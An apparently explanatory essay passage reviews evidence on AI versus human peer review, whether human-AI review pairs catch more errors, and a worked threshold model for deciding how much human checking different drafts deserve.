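*AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) compared whole reviews instead of counting planted errors. The 134 human reviews covered 124 manuscripts and came from a Harvard service that pays experts well to comment on papers before submission. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the same manuscripts, and GPT-5.5, a model from another company, judged each pair of reviews in both orders. GPT-5.5 ranked the AI review higher in 87–100% of pairs, depending on the aspect judged. The AI reviews cited no invented sources and made incorrect claims at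 about a third of the human rate.

An AI judge may prefer AI writing, so King and Worthington also asked three former journal editors to compare ten pairs of reviews without knowing which came from the AI. Dolan (2026) reports in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* that the editors preferred the AI's review in a large majority of cases.

In *Is AI review better than human review?*, the biologist Heng Li (2026) argues that AI models think alike, and that editors can't judge a review's scientific depth without reading the paper as closely as its authors or reviewers have. Li accepts that AI is good at spotting errors, but thinks finding planted errors in trial reports has little in common with most reviewing in the life sciences.

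Authors disagree about the value of AI reviews. In one survey that Li cites, authors rated human reviews higher on everything except clarity and politeness. At AAAI-26, a conference that added an AI review to each of 22,977 papers, authors preferred the AI reviews in more categories than they preferred the human ones. They said the AI's main weaknesses were poor judgement of the big picture, nitpicking and wordiness. These authors did not have to answer the AI point by point, as authors usually must when journal reviewers comment on their papers. Li has seen an AI produce more than 30 comments on one paper, and answering that many minor points could easily take more time than the useful ones save.

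AI reviewers differ a lot in how many weak comments they make. In a test on 78 papers, Paper Reviewer, a tool from Carnegie Mellon researchers, made 4.7 comments per paper with a precision of 95.5%. Two other public tools made 11.1 and 18.6 comments per paper, with precisions of 59.8% and 57.6%. At those rates, an author would get fewer than one weak comment per paper from the Carnegie Mellon tool, and about four and eight from the others.

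There is therefore strong evidence that AI can find more planted errors in trial reports than people can. The evidence is weaker that AI is better at deciding which problems matter, which is also what the surveyed authors complained about. None of these comparisons tested AI reviewers on the everyday drafts that doctors and office workers approve.

### Does a person with an AI critic beat either alone?

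People usually find more errors with an AI critic than without one. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes an early experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which AI critiques helped people find about 50% more flaws in summaries. In another early experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people who could question a language model did better on difficult questions than either the people or the model alone. The models in both experiments were much weaker than today's, which made it easier for a person to add something.

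A person reviewing a stronger AI's work may make the result worse, as doctors did in the diagnostic trial that Sánchez cites and trainees did when they corrected the AI's X-ray forms in Khoobi's experiment. In *Large Language Models for Structured Critical Appraisal of Randomized Controlled Trials*, Olsson (2026) had two medical students assess 12 clinical trials with and without GPT-4o, and had GPT-4o assess them alone. No difference between any two of the three approaches was statistically significant, but a study with two students and an old model could hardly settle which is best.

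How much a person can add depends on how many errors the AI misses and whether the person notices different ones. If an AI catches a share a of errors and a person working separately catches a share h, and their misses are unrelated, together they catch

a + h − ah

Human reviewers caught 27% of the errors in the trial reports. If a person catches errors at that rate, independently of the AI, adding them would raise the share caught from 53% to 66% for the weakest model, but only from 94% to about 96% for a stronger one. A person who catches only errors that the AI also finds adds nothing. In code review, however, ChatGPT repeated only a tenth of people's comments, so the overlap may be small.

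The formula also assumes that neither reviewer influences the other, which is a reason to consider who goes first. An AI that checks first can remove simple errors before they take up anyone's time. But when programmers began from ChatGPT's comments, they seemed to look mainly at what those comments covered. A report of "no problems found" could be worse, since it gives the person the kind of assurance that misled Liu and Gao's models.

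If the AI reviews second, the person works independently and then learns what they may have missed. Stanford HAI's *AI’s Growing Role as Scientific Peer Reviewer* (2026) describes an experiment close to this arrangement, in which James Zou and collaborators randomly gave AI assistance to human reviewers on roughly 20,000 reviews. Even Li, who wants human reviews free of AI influence, accepts that AI feedback is helpful on reviews people have already written. But the person still has to do a full review, so this order improves quality more than it saves time.

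Having an AI review instead of a person makes most sense when errors do little harm, or when tests on known errors show that the person adds almost nothing. Someone may still have to answer for the decision. In *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*, Turner (2026) thinks AI reviews can help improve papers, but that deciding what to publish requires an accountable editor and human reviewers whom the editor trusts.

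### Dividing the effort

Lijo's threshold is one way to decide which drafts a person should spend time reviewing. The table uses invented figures for four drafts, each with a 2% chance of a serious error that takes ten minutes to repair.

| Draft | Minutes to find an error | Minutes lost if it escapes | Checking pays above this error rate | Best checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal meeting notes | 2 | 50 | 5% | None |
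| Market report | 5 | 600 | 0.85% | 4.3 min |
| Same report with figures linked to sources | 1 | 600 | 0.17% | 2.5 min |
| Reply about chest pain | 5 | 6,000 | 0.08% | 15.9 min |

Nobody can express harm to a patient in minutes, so the figure in the last row only indicates very high stakes. But the differences between the rows are large enough that rough figures are useful. Spending five minutes checking each of the four drafts would waste time on the meeting notes and leave the reply about chest pain badly under-checked.

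An AI check changes how many errors are left for the person to find. Suppose 10% of market reports start out wrong and an AI reviewer finds and fixes 80% of the errors, leaving 2%. If the remaining errors are no harder to find, the person's best checking time falls from 12.3 minutes to 4.3. Either way, 0.85 errors per 100 reports escape, so the AI saves time but doesn't make the final reports more accurate. A person who wrongly believes that the AI fixes 95% of errors will assume that only 0.5% of reports are wrong, which is below the threshold for checking, and will stop checking, letting two errors per 100 reports through. Reviewers therefore need to know what share of errors the AI catches in their own kind of draft, which an organisation can measure by planting errors, as it would for a person.

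The AI can do the checks that compare one thing with another, such as figures with a source or a report's conclusion with its findings. A person's time is better spent judging what the draft left out and whether it answers the right question, because the people who rate AI reviews lowest complain about that kind of judgement.

Before an organisation stops checking a type of draft, it needs evidence that the error rate is below the threshold. Lijo calculates that showing this with 95% confidence takes about 3/q† carefully checked drafts with no errors. That is 352 for the market report and about 3,600 for the reply about chest pain. A new version of the AI may make different errors, so the count would have to start again with each update.
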